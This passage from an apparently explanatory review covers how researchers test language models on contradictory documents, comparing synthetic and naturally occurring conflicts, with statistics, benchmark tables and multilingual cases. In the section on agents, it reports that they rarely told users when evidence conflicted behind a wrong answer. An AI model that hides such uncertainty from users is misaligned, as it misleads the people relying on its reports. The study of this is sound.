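| Model | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
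| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The large models, all from 2026, could nearly always give at least one account but gave both only about half the time. How often the less common account appears on the web seems to matter. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of pages supporting it was associated with a 15-point rise in the share of answers that gave both. This association may not be causal. The researchers counted pages in a public collection because companies don't disclose their models' training data.

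GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions, judged the responses and was also one of the models tested. Three of the researchers checked its judging by scoring responses from four models. They gave full marks to 36.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses, while the model gave full marks to 38.8% of its own. It also scored the other three models slightly higher than the researchers did, so the overlap in roles doesn't seem to have distorted the ranking much.

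A larger concern is that some of these accounts may not conflict, and a good answer may not need to include both. The researchers classify 459 of the questions as resting on differences in scope or definition, and only 258 as resting on direct disagreements between reports. In a question about a video game's release, one page gives a date for Europe and the other gives a slightly earlier date for "the west". Another question is about how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. One page gives 78 and the other gives 80, which the researchers describe as a corrected count. A model that gives only the corrected figure receives the same mark as one that gives only the old figure. The score therefore measures how much of the published record a model recalls, rather than whether its answer is reliable.

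### Weaknesses of collected conflicts

Someone has to establish which side of a natural conflict is right, which is sometimes impossible. Hou and colleagues avoid the question by requiring both answers, while Liu and colleagues rely on one worker's judgement. People may even disagree about whether two answers conflict. Nachshoni and colleagues give the example of a question about how much greenhouse gases change the temperature, with the answers 0.45°C and 0.8°C. Both might be correct, because the question doesn't specify a period. A tester can reduce the problem by separating items whose answer an independent record, such as an official vote count, confirms from items without such a record.

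Every method of collection also depends on someone or something noticing the conflict, and the conflicts that go unnoticed may be the ones that models miss too. Some surely do go unnoticed, as when Hou and colleagues give the share of questions that begin with words such as "who" or "what" as 61% in their text but 47% in their table.

If two people search the same files independently, the tester can estimate how many conflicts both have missed:

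estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose one pharmacist finds 40 contradictions in the files, another finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 15 = 80. Together they have found 55, so about 25 remain unfound. The formula assumes that all the conflicts are equally easy to notice. In practice, both people tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

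Models may have been trained on the same natural documents used to test them. Wikipedia is a standard training source, and preparing it for training usually removes the tags editors use to flag contradictions, so a model may have learned both sides of a contradiction without the warning. Nachshoni and colleagues can't rule out that their own data overlaps with training data. A model that has memorised one side may favour it when given both, which adds a context-memory conflict to the one between the documents.

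Asking a model each question without documents gives some idea of what it remembers. The models that Hou and colleagues tested this way matched at least one of the two answers for between 37.5% and 60.4% of the items. But about half the questions in the full dataset take a yes or no, and when one passage supports "yes" and the other "no", either reply matches, even if it is a guess. The open questions are therefore a better test of memory.

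Natural conflicts also go out of date. In an example from CONFLICTS, the expected answer is that 279 people had visited the International Space Station as of March 2024. A later model may give a higher, more recent number and lose marks for it. Editors may also correct a Wikipedia article after the tester copies it, which removes the contradiction for a model with web access. The tester should save every page with its retrieval date and put that date in the question. The question then stays answerable, although it gradually stops being about current facts.

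### Checking the label "natural"

In the text datasets above, the contradictions existed before the test, but people or models made other parts of the items:

| Dataset | Built by | Who wrote the questions | Where the documents came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiContradict | Hou and colleagues | The researchers | Wikipedia, with slight edits |
| QACC | Liu and colleagues | People, for earlier datasets | Google results |
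| ConflictingQA | Wan and colleagues | A language model | Google results |
| CONFLICTS | Cattan and colleagues | Various, including ConflictingQA's model | Google results |
| NatConfQA | Nachshoni and colleagues | Two students | Wikipedia and research summaries |
| ElephantBench | Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Web pages, hidden from the tested model |

The questions can therefore contain traces of the model that wrote them, even if the documents are authentic. If GPT-5.6 Sol phrases questions about disputed facts in a recognisable way, a model could learn to give two answers in response to that phrasing. The checks for artefacts apply to these questions as much as to synthetic passages.

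Later studies may also add synthetic conflicts to a natural dataset. Five queries about misinformation were too few to test anything, so Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries without a conflict from CONFLICTS and, for each, replaced the correct answer in one search result with a false one from GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52.1% of the altered sets and wrongly reported it in 3.1% of the originals. The researchers disclose the change, and their comparison with the originals is a strength. However, the 52.1% is a result on synthetic conflicts, and citing it as a result on CONFLICTS would be misleading.

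Readers can make the same mistake with DynamicQA, which Marjanović and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses disputable facts from Wikipedia's edit histories, as Pan and colleagues explain, so the disputes are natural. But if a researcher takes a question from it and supplies a passage with an invented answer, the model faces a synthetic conflict about a fact that people have disputed. Readers therefore can't tell from the dataset's name alone which kind of conflict the model received.

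Similar names add to the confusion. *ConflictRAG*, the 2026 paper that introduced NQ-Conflict, describes ConflictQA as naturally occurring, but more than one dataset has that name, and the one by Xie and colleagues contains synthetic conflicts. Readers can check such a claim by following the citation to the dataset and looking for a few of its passages in the original source. If a passage exists only in the dataset, a person or program probably wrote it for the test.

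## What happens when both kinds of conflict are tested

A few studies compare results on natural and synthetic conflicts. They can show whether natural conflicts are equally hard, whether the same models do best on them, and whether the models fail in the same way. But the two kinds of conflict rarely differ only in origin. If the pharmacy's assistant handles 90% of the edited leaflets correctly and 70% of the outdated ones, the gap may arise because the outdated leaflets are longer or cover less familiar medicines.

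### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

After swapping names in real passages, Longpre and colleagues had found that models often kept their stored answers. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, asked whether this also happens when nobody edits the passage. They took six existing question sets in which each question comes with a real passage containing the answer, and tested each model in three stages:

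1. The model answers every question without the passage.
2. Programs remove the questions that it answered correctly, and those where its answer doesn't contradict the passage, for example because it is only too broad. The remaining questions are those on which a real passage contradicts a wrong stored answer.
3. The model answers the remaining questions again, this time with the passage. It may switch to the correct answer, keep its stored answer or switch to another wrong answer.

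In one item, the stored answer is that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, while the passage correctly gives the disease as cholera. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are now history. On the two question sets for which Longpre and colleagues had reported results, the models kept their stored answers this often:

| | Edited passages, Longpre and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, real passages | Mixtral 8x7B, real passages | GPT-3.5 Turbo, real passages |
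|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | up to 20% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| NewsQA | up to 75% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Across all six datasets, the three main models kept between 0.1% and 6.2% of their stored answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which appears only in an appendix, kept 12.0% of its stored answers on TriviaQA. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models rarely ignore a real document that contradicts them, and that such cases are not a significant practical problem.

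Llama 2 7B switched to the correct answer in 77.0% of cases on average and to another wrong answer in 21.3%. The second figure overstates the errors. When the researchers inspected 100 such responses from Mixtral, 42 were wrong only in format and 23 were correct.

#### What changed besides the documents

The gap between 75% and under 1% is far too large to be chance, but the use of real documents may not have caused it. In the 2021 experiment, the edited passage contradicted a correct stored answer, whereas in this one the passage was right and the stored answer was wrong. A model has probably seen a correct answer many times in training. But because the first stage has it answer every question, its wrong answers may be little more than guesses, which are easier to override. Xie and colleagues had tried to screen out such guesses before testing.

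The models also differ. Much of T5's tendency to repeat its stored answers came from training on the question sets themselves. Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo had instead been trained to follow instructions, and Kortukov and colleagues chose, from 30 wordings, the instruction that produced the most correct answers. For Natural Questions and NewsQA, that instruction was to extract the information directly from the context.

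Scoring and filtering also affected the results. The researchers used a trained program to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, because exact matching treats "three" and "3" as different. When they reran Llama 2 7B on the same passages with exact matching and without the filtering, the share of kept answers rose from 1.4% to 7.3% on Natural Questions and from 1.3% to 8.0% on HotpotQA. Many of the extra cases involved no conflict, because the stored answer was correct but worded differently.

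ChatGPT and GPT-4 also gave up stored answers when they read passages written for Xie and colleagues' study, so the conflicting text does not have to come from a real document. Real passages and fluent ones written for a study are both plausible, but a passage with a swapped name may not be. In *Task Matters*, plausible text also had the stronger effect on the newer GPT-5.2.

### The wrong answer inside the right passage

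Real documents revealed a failure that edited ones had hidden. Kortukov and colleagues read the cases in which a model had kept its wrong answer and noticed that this answer often appeared in the passage. For example, one model was asked to name the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model kept its stored answer, Beyoncé.

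A model is more likely to keep a wrong stored answer if the passage mentions it, an effect the researchers call parametric bias. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong stored answer appeared in the passage in 5 to 28% of all conflict items, depending on the question set, but in 32 to 88% of the items where the model kept that answer. A mention raised the rate of kept answers by 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and by 2.4 to 21.4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

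Entity substitution could hardly have revealed this, because the program replaces every mention of the original answer. If it changes "three grams" to "four grams" throughout a leaflet, an assistant that learned "three grams" won't find that answer in the text. A real leaflet might mention both the current and the old limit: "The limit is now three grams a day. Earlier editions of this leaflet gave four." An assistant that learned "four grams" could take the second sentence as confirmation of its outdated answer.

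A passage that mentions several plausible answers may be harder to read, so a correlation alone doesn't show that mentioning them causes the failure. Kortukov and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the passages in two ways.

The researchers first masked the stored answer by replacing its first token with a space. Llama 2 7B then kept its answer less often, for example in 0.7% of cases on SearchQA instead of 2.2%. But its share of correct answers didn't rise, and on SearchQA it fell by 0.6 points. The researchers suspect that limited reading ability accounts for some of the model's failures to find the right answer.

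They then did the reverse and added the stored answer to the input, after the passage and behind the words "Unrelated text". A person would ignore it. Llama 2 7B kept its stored answer much more often:

| | Original passage | Stored answer masked | Stored answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 2.9% | 11.0% |

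This is good evidence that a mention has an effect, but weaker evidence that the effect comes from what the model has stored, because a model might wrongly pick any name of the right type from the passage. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding a random wrong answer of the same type to other copies of the passage and counting how often the model gives it.

Using a larger model or fine-tuning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. On average, the added answer raised the share of kept answers by 7.9 points for Llama 2 7B, 4.8 for Llama 2 70B, and 4.3 for the 7B model after fine-tuning. Including examples of correctly answered questions in the prompt did not help.

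Real web pages often mention a model's stored answer. Kortukov and colleagues tested this with questions from FreshQA, whose answers change over time. Each model's stored answer appeared on the page containing the current answer in 23 to 33% of cases, and roughly half of those stored answers were wrong. For instance, the Wikipedia article on the president of the United States mentioned Donald Trump seven times at a time when he was not in office.

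Unedited passages led the researchers to a failure that nobody had built into a test. They then checked its cause using edited copies of the same passages.

### Twenty-seven natural conflicts in company files

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit claim that synthetic conflicts are as hard as natural ones. They collected 491 questions that people had asked company systems in China, in six fields including medicine, law and energy. They added retrieved documents and an average of eight instructions to each question, such as how to format the answer or what to do when evidence is missing. Of the benchmark's 983 items, 309 contain a factual conflict.

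Only 27 of those conflicts were already in the documents. For the other 282, a language model took a fact from a correct passage, such as a number, a date or a name, changed it, and wrote a new passage around the false version. Experts then checked the items. All the conflicts come from one collection of questions, and the same judge scored the responses, so this comparison holds far more constant than the one between the 2021 and 2024 studies. Average results were as follows:

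| | Natural (27 items) | Synthetic (282 items) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the conflict | 36.0% | 32.2% | 3.8 |
| Followed all the instructions | 16.0% | 15.6% | 0.4 |
| Average share of instructions followed | 79.3% | 76.7% | 2.6 |
| Covered the relevant information | 55.1% | 53.2% | 2.0 |
| Claims supported by the documents (faithfulness) | 82.7% | 68.4% | 14.3 |

Miao and colleagues regard the first two rows as the core measures and conclude that their synthetic conflicts replicate the difficulty of real ones.

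#### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test can't support this conclusion. It assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption, but a small sample often can't reveal a difference even when one exists. The p-value of 0.12 for conflict recognition could mean that the two kinds of conflict are equally hard, or that 27 items are too few to detect a difference.

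An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that they are equal. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and calculates a confidence interval for the actual difference. The test supports equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin:

−margin < lower end of the interval and upper end of the interval < +margin

With few items the interval is wide, so by default the test fails to show equivalence. The result also depends on the margin, which Miao and colleagues set at 20 percentage points. At that margin, and with a large enough sample, synthetic conflicts recognised 32% of the time could count as equivalent to natural ones recognised 13% or 51% of the time. The best of the 13 models in the study, DeepSeek-R1, recognised 44.3% of the conflicts and the worst, GPT-4.1, recognised 18.5%, so the margin covers most of the gap between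 them.

A rough check shows how little 27 items can establish. For one model that recognises 36% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones:

standard error, natural = √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 27) ≈ 9.2 points

standard error, synthetic = √(0.322 × 0.678 ÷ 282) ≈ 2.8 points

standard error of the difference = √(9.2² + 2.8²) ≈ 9.7 points

95% interval = 3.8 ± 1.96 × 9.7, or about −15 to +23 points

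The upper end lies outside the margin, so this model would fail the test even with 20 points of tolerance. The published interval passes because the researchers averaged over several models before they calculated it. Averaging narrows the interval because one model's lucky guesses offset another's bad ones, but it adds no natural items. Every model answered the same 27, and if those are unusually easy, they are unusually easy for all the models. The narrow interval is therefore evidence about whether other models would do about as well on these 27 conflicts. Predicting how models will handle new conflicts, such as the next contradiction in a company's own files, requires testing them on more natural conflicts.

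How many more natural items the study would need depends on the margin. To fit a single model's interval within 10 points either way, the study would need about 126 natural items, even if the observed difference were exactly zero. No number of natural items would be enough for a margin of 5 points, because the 282 synthetic items alone contribute more than 5 points of uncertainty.

#### The difference in faithfulness

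Faithfulness, the share of a response's claims that the retrieved documents support, was 14.3 points lower on the synthetic conflicts, which the researchers attribute to the engineered contradictions. This counts against the claim of equivalence, because it suggests that the models detected about the same share of both kinds of conflict but responded to them differently. Perhaps the planted passages led the models to answer from their own knowledge, which would count as unsupported, but the averages can't show whether this happened. The equivalence margin is also wider than 14.3 points, so if the interval were narrow enough, even faithfulness would count as equivalent under the same rule.

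Two other features of the benchmark could affect the comparison. Some items include an explicit instruction on how to handle contradictions, and all 13 models recognised more conflicts on those items. The gap between natural and synthetic items will shift if one kind includes the instruction more often. Miao and colleagues also used a language model to look for contradictions already in the documents, so the 27 natural conflicts may be ones that language models detect easily. Because the comparison averages over models, it can't show whether the model that is best on synthetic conflicts is also best on natural ones.

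### The same detector on edited passages and web pages

ConflictBench, the test set in *ConflictScore*, allows a comparison of rankings. The model has to say whether the supplied documents disagree about a claim. The researchers assembled the items from existing datasets. In ContraQA, people had rewritten passages so that they contradict the originals. In MacNoise, a program had swapped names or a GPT model had rewritten the text. The web pages come from ConflictingQA. (A further subset covers people and places that share a name, which is not a conflict under the strict definition.)

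For three recent models, the table gives the mean of accuracy on items with a conflict and accuracy on control items, calculated from the published results. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA, rewritten passages | 95.3% | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| MacNoise, from Natural Questions | 92.2% | 90.5% | 85.9% |
| MacNoise, from TriviaQA | 93.8% | 91.8% | 89.7% |
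| ConflictingQA, web pages | 88.5% | 91.8% | 84.3% |

Gemini leads on all three synthetic subsets, but GPT-5.4 mini leads on the web pages. If the difference is real, someone who chose a model by its score on edited passages would have picked the wrong one for web pages.

The lead of about 3 points on the web subset may not be real, because the subset has only 79 control items and the margin of error is about 6 points. The result is clearer on conflict items alone, where GPT-5.4 mini detected 97.5% of the 355 conflicts and Gemini detected 93.5%.

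The choice of measure also affects the ranking. *ConflictScore* reports F1, which combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. By F1, Gemini ranks last on the web pages, behind Claude Haiku 4.5. But 82% of the web items contain a conflict, so a model that always reported one would score 90%. The same strategy would score only 69% on ContraQA. F1 therefore barely penalises false alarms on the web subset, where Claude Haiku 4.5 reported a conflict in 29% of the controls.

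On ContraQA, by contrast, Claude raised no false alarms, and the most likely explanation is how the controls were made. In the synthetic subsets, each control item has one document that supports the claim and two random documents from other questions, which a model can easily dismiss. The controls in the web subset are real search results about the same question, and they include qualifications and digressions. A fair comparison would need equally difficult controls, such as three passages on the same subject that agree with each other.

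The labels also come from different sources. Claude Instant and GPT-4 labelled the pages for ConflictingQA, which includes only pages on which the two models agreed. This filter removes pages that are hard for models to classify, so the web subset may be easier than the web as a whole.

The researchers examined 50 of Gemini's errors across all the subsets. In 28 of them, the label was wrong or out of date and the model was not at fault, so scores above 90% are close to the limit of what these labels can measure. In another 11, the document was inconsistent. One web page about cats first reports research suggesting that they can read human emotions, then concludes that there is no evidence for it. The page is labeled as supporting the claim that cats understand emotions, but the model judged that it contradicts the claim. Both published examples of this error come from the web pages. A passage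 written to support one answer is unlikely to contradict itself, so a test made only of such passages would rarely produce this kind of error.

Detecting a conflict on request is also easier than handling it in a longer text. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 mini wrote short reports from 100 of the same sets of conflicting web pages. On average, 51% of the claims in a report had at least one document supporting them and one contradicting them. An instruction to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered this only to 50%. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because two sentences that each attribute a view to its source can still both be counted. Even so, the model's 97.5% detection rate is weak evidence of how openly it will present a dispute when writing a report.

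### Agents that have to find the conflict themselves

In the experiments so far, the conflict is already in the model's input. An agent, a language model in a program that lets it search the web, run code and take many steps, may have to find the contradictory evidence first. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested agents in two settings, which they call controlled and naturally occurring conflict. (Two of them had also worked on *Task Matters*.)

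In the controlled setting, the agent receives a question with two passages that give different answers. The questions come from Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA, whose conflicts are synthetic, and from WikiContradict, whose conflicts occur naturally. "Controlled" refers only to when the agent receives the conflict, not to its origin.

For the naturally occurring setting, the researchers used three sets of difficult research questions, GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. They selected a question for a given model if the model passed three checks:

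1. Without any tools, it gives a definite answer.
2. Asked whether it stands by that answer, it says yes.
3. The answer is wrong.

The agent then tries to answer the question with its tools. If it finds the correct answer, this contradicts the answer the model had stored. But an agent that searches badly may never find evidence against its stored answer. In that case, the stored answer is wrong, but the agent has not seen any information that conflicts with it. A low score can therefore reflect poor searching as well as poor handling of conflicts.

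Conflicts sharply reduced accuracy in the controlled setting, but their effect varied on the research questions. In the controlled setting, an agent running on GPT-5 correctly answered 3.2% of the questions with contradictory passages and 58.4% of the controls. Accuracy also fell by more than 30 percentage points for the other three agents with results in this setting. On the research questions, GPT-5's accuracy on MoNaCo was 30.1% with a wrong stored answer and 50.2% on the controls. But the two Qwen agents did significantly better on BrowseComp questions that they had confidently got wrong before than on the controls. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 14.0% of those questions and 3.0% of the controls.

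The controls explain part of this. In the controlled setting, the controls use the same question with two passages that agree on the correct answer, so the agent only has to copy it. The 55-point gap for GPT-5 therefore reflects both the harm from a contradiction and the help from seeing only the correct answer. For the research questions, the controls are different questions, which the model either got right or had no firm answer to. For the Qwen agents on BrowseComp, nearly all the controls were questions the model had no firm answer to. A model may have no firm answer because the subject is obscure, and obscure subjects are also harder to research.

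Sun and colleagues also measured how often an agent that ended up with a wrong answer told the user about a specific uncertainty, for example by naming two sources that disagree. The count of wrong answers on GAIA in this table is an estimate from the published accuracies:

| Model behind the agent | Told the user, controlled setting | Told the user, GAIA | Wrong answers on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
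| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 68.0% | 22.8% | about 78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.3% | 16.7% | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.0% | 0.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.3% | 0.0% | about 24 |

The rates on GAIA are much lower, but the agents are in the same order in both columns, apart from the tie at zero. However, some of the GAIA rates are based on very few responses. The figure for Qwen3.5-27B is one response out of six, and the zero for Qwen3.5-9B is based on four, so one more admission of uncertainty would have moved Qwen3.5-9B from last place to first. Only Nemotron and GPT-5 gave enough wrong answers for their rates to mean much, and those two are in the same order in both columns.

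Nemotron's drop from 68.0% to 22.8% is large enough to take seriously. An agent given two contradictory passages together can hardly miss the disagreement, but an agent on a long search may read the second account many steps after the first, or never. A rate measured on conflicts supplied at the start may therefore not reliably predict what an agent will tell users after a long search.

Prompting models to address conflicts had a similar effect in both kinds of test. A prompt that mentioned contradictions had already helped Llama 3 on WikiContradict. When Sun and colleagues told their agents to acknowledge conflicts and uncertainty, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers on MoNaCo that included such an admission rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, although its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. GPT-5 was also the main judge of these admissions, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on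 72% of a deliberately difficult sample. Small differences between agents therefore mean little, but scoring error could not plausibly explain an increase of 59 points.

### Photographs, classifiers and translation

Researchers have trained detectors of image-text conflicts on synthetic mismatches and then tested them on real ones. For *NewsCLIPpings* (2021), Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach used a program to match authentic news photographs with plausible captions from other stories, so only the mismatch is synthetic. *VERITE*, by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), contains pairs that fact-checkers had already investigated, so many of its false captions had misled people before they were used in a test. Detectors trained on the synthetic mismatches are less accurate on these pairs. The origin of the mismatches is again only one possible reason, because *VERITE* includes captions that misdescribe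 the right photograph as well as photographs taken from another story, and the pictures that attract fact-checkers differ from everyday newspaper photographs.

Two older studies of other tasks found the same incomplete transfer, and both had much more naturally occurring data. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems on text with scrambled letters and simulated typing errors, and on text with real human spelling mistakes. Both kinds of error made the translations much worse. Training on scrambled words made a system resistant to them but did little for human mistakes, which follow patterns that random scrambling doesn't reproduce. Training on a mixture that included human mistakes worked better.

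*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions used artificial changes such as blur or noise, and others used new photographs taken or collected in a different way. Classifiers with higher accuracy on the standard test generally did better on the new photographs, but resistance to artificial changes often brought little or no added resistance to natural ones. For conflicts, the equivalent would be a model that learns to withstand edited leaflets without getting any better at handling outdated ones. These systems are now old and did not deal with contradictions, so the two studies give a reason to test for this but don't show that it happens.

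### Crossing real text with right and wrong answers

The comparison between Longpre and colleagues and Kortukov and colleagues is hard to interpret because two things changed at once. The text went from edited to real, and the stored answer went from right to wrong. A cleaner experiment would test all four combinations with the same models, prompts and scoring. At the pharmacy, where the correct limit is three grams, they would look like this:

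- Real text, right stored answer. The assistant has learned "three grams" and reads an outdated leaflet that gives four. This would show whether a model holds on to a correct answer against errors that people have published.
- Real text, wrong stored answer. The assistant has learned "four grams" and reads the current leaflet. This would show whether it accepts a genuine correction, which is what Kortukov and colleagues measured.
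- Written text, right stored answer. The assistant has learned "three grams" and reads a leaflet, made for the test, that gives four. Most tests with synthetic conflicts are of this kind, and they show how well a model resists manufactured errors.
- Written text, wrong stored answer. The assistant has learned "four grams" and reads a leaflet made for the test that correctly gives three. This would show whether a model accepts a correction that lacks the marks of a real document. The dataset of Xie and colleagues already contains such items.

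Suppose the experiment produced these invented shares of kept stored answers:

| | Stored answer right | Stored answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 20% | 4% |
| Written text | 24% | 8% |

The effect of each factor is the average difference it makes while the other stays the same:

effect of real text = ½ × [(20 − 24) + (4 − 8)] = −4 points

effect of a right stored answer = ½ × [(20 − 4) + (24 − 8)] = 16 points

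In this example, real documents account for 4 points of the 20-point gap between 24% and 4%, and the correctness of the stored answer accounts for the other 16. Someone who knew only the 24% and the 4% might attribute the whole gap to real documents. If the figure for real text and a right stored answer were 4% instead of 20%, models would abandon correct answers as readily as wrong ones whenever the text was real. Tests with written text would then make models look far more resistant to error than they are.

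The columns, which separate right stored answers from wrong ones, are harder to fill than the rows. One model can't have both a right and a wrong stored answer to the same question, and the questions it gets right tend to concern better-known subjects. GPT-4 was most likely to keep its answers on popular subjects, so an effect of popularity could be mistaken for an effect of being right. The tester can avoid this by using two models and picking equal numbers of questions that only the first answers correctly and that only the second does. Every question then appears once in each column, and each model supplies half the answers in each column.

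For the rows, the tester can have a language model reword each real passage without changing its facts. Both versions should mention the stored answer equally often, because otherwise parametric bias would look like an effect of real text.

Real text that contradicts a right answer will be the hardest material to find. CONFLICTS contains hardly any misinformation, but it has more outdated information, which suggests that old pages are easier to find. With 400 questions in each cell and rates around 20%, each rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Testing whether the effect of real text depends on the stored answer being right requires comparing two differences, which doubles the margin to about 8 points.

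## Which languages and cultures the conflicts come from

Real text that contradicts a correct answer is hard to find in English and harder in most other languages. The natural datasets described so far come almost entirely from English Wikipedia and English web pages. The main exception is EnterpriseRAG, whose questions come from China.

Suppose the pharmacy's customers also write in French and Bengali. The tester can extend the test to them in three ways:

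- Translate the English leaflets, including the altered doses, into French and Bengali. All three languages then have the same items, which makes results easy to compare, but every item still reflects the place where the English leaflets came from.
- Take a genuine Bengali leaflet and insert a false dose into the English leaflet for the same medicine. This shows which of the two documents the assistant follows, and whether that changes with the language of the question. The conflict itself remains synthetic.
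- Collect leaflets that already disagree. Only this shows which contradictions occur in each language, but the French and Bengali items will differ in subject and difficulty, so their scores are hard to compare.

### The same conflicts in ten languages

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CLEAR, a framework that uses synthetic conflicts translated from English. The conflicts come from the ConflictQA dataset of Xie and colleagues and cover 898 questions with a name as the answer and 1,000 true-or-false questions that require some reasoning. (The paper's abstract lists a different dataset, ConflictingQA, as one of the sources.) Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the questions, answers and passages into nine other languages, and people checked the translations.

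A translation program can remove a synthetic conflict by correcting the false statement. If it has learned that the limit is three grams, it might change the false "four grams" back to "three". Gemini was therefore told in the prompt that some of the text was deliberate misinformation and that it should translate the false statements faithfully.

Each of six models from 2024 and 2025 first answered the questions in every language without a passage. If its answer was right, it then received a passage that contradicted it, and the researchers counted how often it kept the right answer. If its answer was wrong, it received a correct passage, and they counted how often it switched to the right answer. The table gives the averages over the six models when the question and passage were in the same language:

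| Language | Kept a right answer, names | Kept a right answer, true or false | Corrected a wrong answer, names | Corrected a wrong answer, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 10.7% | 29.7% | 83.2% | 85.7% |
| Bengali | 12.4% | 25.9% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| Chinese | 16.4% | 28.3% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| English | 13.7% | 30.7% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| French | 12.8% | 29.9% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| German | 13.4% | 30.3% | 81.0% | 86.8% |
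| Icelandic | 14.3% | 30.5% | 79.3% | 82.5% |
| Japanese | 15.3% | 26.0% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| Swahili | 11.1% | 28.2% | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| Turkish | 13.2% | 25.1% | 81.5% | 86.8% |

Zhao and colleagues count a model as resilient to misleading text if it keeps its correct answer. However, the prompt told the models to answer from the supplied passage, so a model that kept its answer also failed to follow the instruction.

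The type of task mattered more than the language. Models kept a right answer about twice as often on the true-or-false questions, which the researchers attribute to the reasoning these questions require. The true-or-false format may also explain some of the difference, because a model that can't make sense of a passage and guesses will keep a right answer half the time with only two options, but will almost never guess the right name.

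On the true-or-false questions in Icelandic, Llama 3.1 8B kept 47.2% of its right answers, but this more likely reflects poor reading than firm knowledge. It corrected only 61.5% of its wrong answers, and guessing would give about 50% on both measures. In English, the same model kept 26.1% and corrected 90.1%, so it was clearly reading the passage.

The researchers conclude that on reasoning questions, a language's influence depends on how much training text it has, while on names, a shared script matters more. The averages support this only weakly. On the true-or-false questions, Icelandic is almost level with English, and Afrikaans is ahead of Chinese and Japanese. The researchers also note that Swahili passages, unlike Chinese ones, did about as well on names as on the reasoning questions. But Swahili has the lowest correction rate of the ten languages in the table on both, so the small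 difference between its two rates doesn't show that it does well on names.

Comparisons between languages also use different questions, because a model can keep a right answer only on questions it could already answer in that language. Aya Expanse 8B knew 38.4% of the names in English but 10.1% in Bengali, which leaves about 345 questions in English and 91 in Bengali. Its rate of 8.8% in Bengali therefore represents only eight kept answers. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that a model answers correctly in both languages.

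The scoring method can also favour some languages. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each answer named the right person or thing. It accepted more answers than exact matching did in every language, by an average of 3.5 percentage points in English and 8.1 in Icelandic. Exact matching alone would have made the models look worse in Icelandic, relative to English, than they were. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the six models tested. A check by native speakers would show whether it was right to accept the extra answers in Icelandic.

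### When the translation is right and the label is wrong

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that translated items don't fully capture the features specific to texts originally written in a language, such as people and things rooted in a culture or how arguments are usually structured. Native items, which are first written in the language of the test, can include these features. Culture can also determine whether two statements conflict at all.

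The correct answer may depend on the country. Suppose the painkiller's official limit is three grams in the pharmacy's country and four in another. The tester translates the altered leaflet, with its false limit of four grams, for customers in the other country. The translation is accurate, but four grams is the correct limit there, so the assistant loses marks for giving those customers the right dose.

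Dates may follow different calendars. A box from Thailand might give 2570 as the expiry year while an English description gives 2027. The Thai calendar is 543 years ahead, so both mean the same year. The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia on 25 October 1917 by the calendar Russia used then, and on 7 November by the one used today. A program that only checks whether dates differ would label both pairs as conflicts.

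English texts call the capital of the Falkland Islands Stanley, and Argentine texts call it Puerto Argentino. These names are compatible because they refer to the same town, but the British and Argentine claims to the islands conflict.

Customs differ too. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) cite a dataset by Yin and colleagues with questions about the usual colour of a wedding dress in different countries. Li and colleagues point out that people can accept another culture's different customs, whereas competing claims to a territory exclude each other.

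These compatible pairs are not conflicts under the strict definition, because both statements can be true once the question specifies the country or the calendar. A tester can catch them by asking a local reader of each translated item whether both statements could be true where they live. Checking only whether the translation is accurate would miss them.

### Genuine articles in one language, altered articles in English

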